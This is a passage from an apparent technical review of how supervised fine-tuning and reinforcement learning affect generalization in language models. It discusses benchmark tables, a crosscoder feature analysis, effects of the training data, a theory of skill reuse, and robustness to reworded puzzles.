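SFT and RL were about equally good for mathematics, but SFT lowered all five general scores and RL raised four. The largest drop, on CommonsenseQA, is hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% before RL, about what guessing gives on five-option questions, and 50.5% after. Mathematics training is unlikely to have improved the model's common sense that much, so RL probably made it better at giving answers that could be scored. SFT may have made Qwen2.5-7B worse at this.

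Shi and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations. They used a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features. For each feature, they measured how much it contributes to the trained model relative to the base model:

$$\text{NRN} = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{trained}}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert W_{\text{trained}}\rVert}$$

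Here $W$ is the set of weights that turns the feature back into a model's activations. A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the trained model. Most features were near 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

The researchers then took questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the RL model than in the base model across all tasks. Switching these features off made the RL model worse, and amplifying them in the base model made it better, even on tasks not used to select them. RL therefore seems to strengthen something the base model already has. The selection didn't include the SFT model, so SFT might have strengthened the same features.

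### How the training data change the result

Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long traces can improve a model on tasks well outside the traces' subject. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with checked solutions from Qwen3-32B, and varied the data and the schedule. The table shows percentage scores on mathematics, programming (LiveCodeBench), science (GPQA Diamond) and instruction following (IFEval).

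| Training | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long traces, eight passes | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Long traces, one pass | 92.9 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| Same solutions without the traces | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Long traces for a number game | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| NuminaMath, with lower-quality solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

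The one-pass run used smaller batches, so it had the same number of parameter updates as the eight-pass run. During the eight-pass run, scores outside mathematics often fell at first, then rose above their starting level. A researcher who stopped training early could conclude that SFT only makes models memorise.

In the number game Countdown, as in GeneralPoints, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on long traces for this game raised scores in programming and science, though instruction-following scores fell by about 3 points. This contrasts sharply with Chu and colleagues' result, but the starting model was also newer and probably stronger. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models gained little from the same long traces or got worse, and tended to write more without reasoning better. The smallest reasoning-distilled students may have the same problem.

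These comparisons are between SFT models and their starting points. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared SFT directly with RL in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the DAPO set of mathematics questions, one with RL and the others with SFT on correct solutions from different sources. RL raised the average over twelve general tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one solution per question, as in the main SFT experiments, did less well.

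In their main text, Hou and colleagues give separate results for five of the twelve tests, which they chose as representative. The averages below come from those five and show how much the outcome depends on one of them, MMLU-Pro.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Five mathematics tests | Five general tests | Four general tests, without MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| RL | 50.9 | 43.4 | 42.9 |
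| SFT on solutions by Qwen3-14B | 50.3 | 31.6 | 39.3 |
| SFT on solutions by the RL model | 51.3 | 37.8 | 42.5 |
| SFT on 70% RL model's solutions, 30% Qwen3-14B's | 51.9 | 39.4 | 43.9 |

The model that learned from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45.7% for the RL model. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing gives about 10%. A score that far below chance suggests that the scoring failed to extract most of the student's answers, perhaps because they were too long or in the wrong format. Without MMLU-Pro, the RL model's lead over this student shrinks from 11.8 points to 3.6, and the student trained on mixed data scores slightly higher than the RL model. Much of RL's apparent advantage in generalization may therefore come from finishing with a readable answer.

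RL had generated eight solutions per question, so the researchers then built SFT sets to match that amount of data. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced, SFT came close to RL on the general tests. When they added about 98,000 wrong solutions to match RL's total, SFT did as well or better. The best mixture at this size, with 90% of its solutions from the RL model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, generalized better than RL.

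This is strong evidence against the idea that SFT can only memorise. But the best SFT data came mostly from a model that had already been trained with RL, so the experiment shows that a student can learn through SFT what another model gained from RL. It doesn't show that developers could have done without RL.

Hou and colleagues suggest that larger sets help because they include rarer ways of solving a problem. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, identified 138 methods, and showed that larger sets cover more of them. However, they count a method as covered only if it appears at least 100 times. A method that appears 20 times with one solution per question would appear about 160 times with eight, so some of the increase would occur even if the extra solutions added no new methods. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap to data and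 tries to narrow it in models that process images by filtering the SFT examples.

### What RL can learn from its own attempts

RL might help models handle rewording because the model tries several approaches to each question and learns which ones work. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of this in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*. They distinguish skills, such as adding two numbers, from routing, which decides what information each skill receives. With one example solution per question, certain skills always appear with certain kinds of routing, so a student can copy the combination without learning to separate the two. RL produces varied attempts, and the reward favours those in which the right skill gets the right input.

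For AIW Friends, suppose a student lists everyone in the circle, Alice included, in a share $q$ = 0.02 of its attempts. This opening always leads to the right answer, while other openings succeed 5% of the time. The overall success rate is then $P$ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 7%. Among the successful attempts, the good opening is more common than before by

$$\frac{q(1-q)\,\Delta}{P} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.98 \times 0.95}{0.069} \approx 0.27$$

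where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two success rates. The good opening thus makes up 29% of the attempts that earn a reward, compared with 2% of all attempts, and RL will make it more frequent. If the student never used this opening, $q$ would be zero and RL would have nothing to reinforce. Even at 2%, a batch of eight attempts contains a good opening only about 15% of the time.

However, the reward doesn't penalize a shortcut that works on every training problem. If the number that matters comes first in all of them, a student that adds 1 to the first number answers correctly and gets the reward every time. RL would therefore strengthen this habit just as SFT would. To unlearn it under either method, the student needs training problems in which the order changes.

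Kong and colleagues tested their theory with tasks that apply several functions to a string of characters. The models trained on chains of three functions and then had to solve new chains of four. RL let them separate the functions and recombine them. When the researchers withheld one function from RL, the models could later learn to use it in combinations only by practising combinations that included it, not by practising it alone. The best results came when SFT covered every function and RL focused on combinations missing from the SFT examples.

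A chain of four functions takes more steps than a chain of three, so these tests make the task harder instead of rewording it. They suggest that RL helps models reuse what they know, but they don't show that an RL-trained model will succeed equally often on two versions of an easy puzzle.

### Transfer to new tasks and steadiness across wordings

Most of this research measures transfer, which is how much training on one kind of task improves performance on another. A model can transfer well and still depend on the wording. In tests by Guha and colleagues, OpenThinker3-7B, which had only SFT, averaged 55.3% over 12 benchmarks, while three models of similar size whose training included RL averaged between 51.6% and 53.2%. It also outscored all three on two mathematics contests and a programming test, which were among the four benchmarks not used to develop its training data. Yet it solved only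 7% of AIW Friends. Even if the slogan about SFT and RL is right about transfer, it doesn't establish what causes failures on reworded puzzles.

Distillation doesn't seem to cause the fragility on the Alice puzzles. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus showed it without any training on long reasoning traces. Nezhurina and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5 models of several sizes did very badly on AIW Friends, so distillation could not have lowered the scores of students built on them by much. A student's scores can also become more uneven as it improves. If a model that failed all six variations of a puzzle learns to solve three, the spread between variations grows even though none has become harder for it.

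Distillation could still create failures on tasks that the starting model solved reliably. Chu, Shi and their colleagues found drops in performance after SFT that make this plausible, although answer formats may explain part of the drops. The control questions about Alice's siblings would be a good test, because conventional models did well on nearly every version of them.

Distillation more likely leaves in place a weakness the starting model already had. The larger students solve many more of the puzzles than conventional models do, but they still fail on particular versions. SFT doesn't have to leave this weakness in place, since Hou and colleagues' results suggest that students can learn much more from varied solutions to the same question. But more solutions don't add new wordings of the question, and more data alone doesn't guarantee consistent performance across versions. Trained on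 1,000 traces, s1.1-32B scored higher on AIW Friends than R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was trained on about 800,000.

RL, as applied to open models by early 2025, did not remove the weakness. Scores for DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Light-R1-32B all fluctuated, and VAR-MATH found large drops in strict scores for small RL models, though random errors account for much of that. RL may still reduce the problem, since it improved recovery from distractions in the one controlled test of that ability. Whether it also makes success rates more even across versions of a task probably depends on how varied the wording of its training problems is, and none of these experiments isolated that factor.
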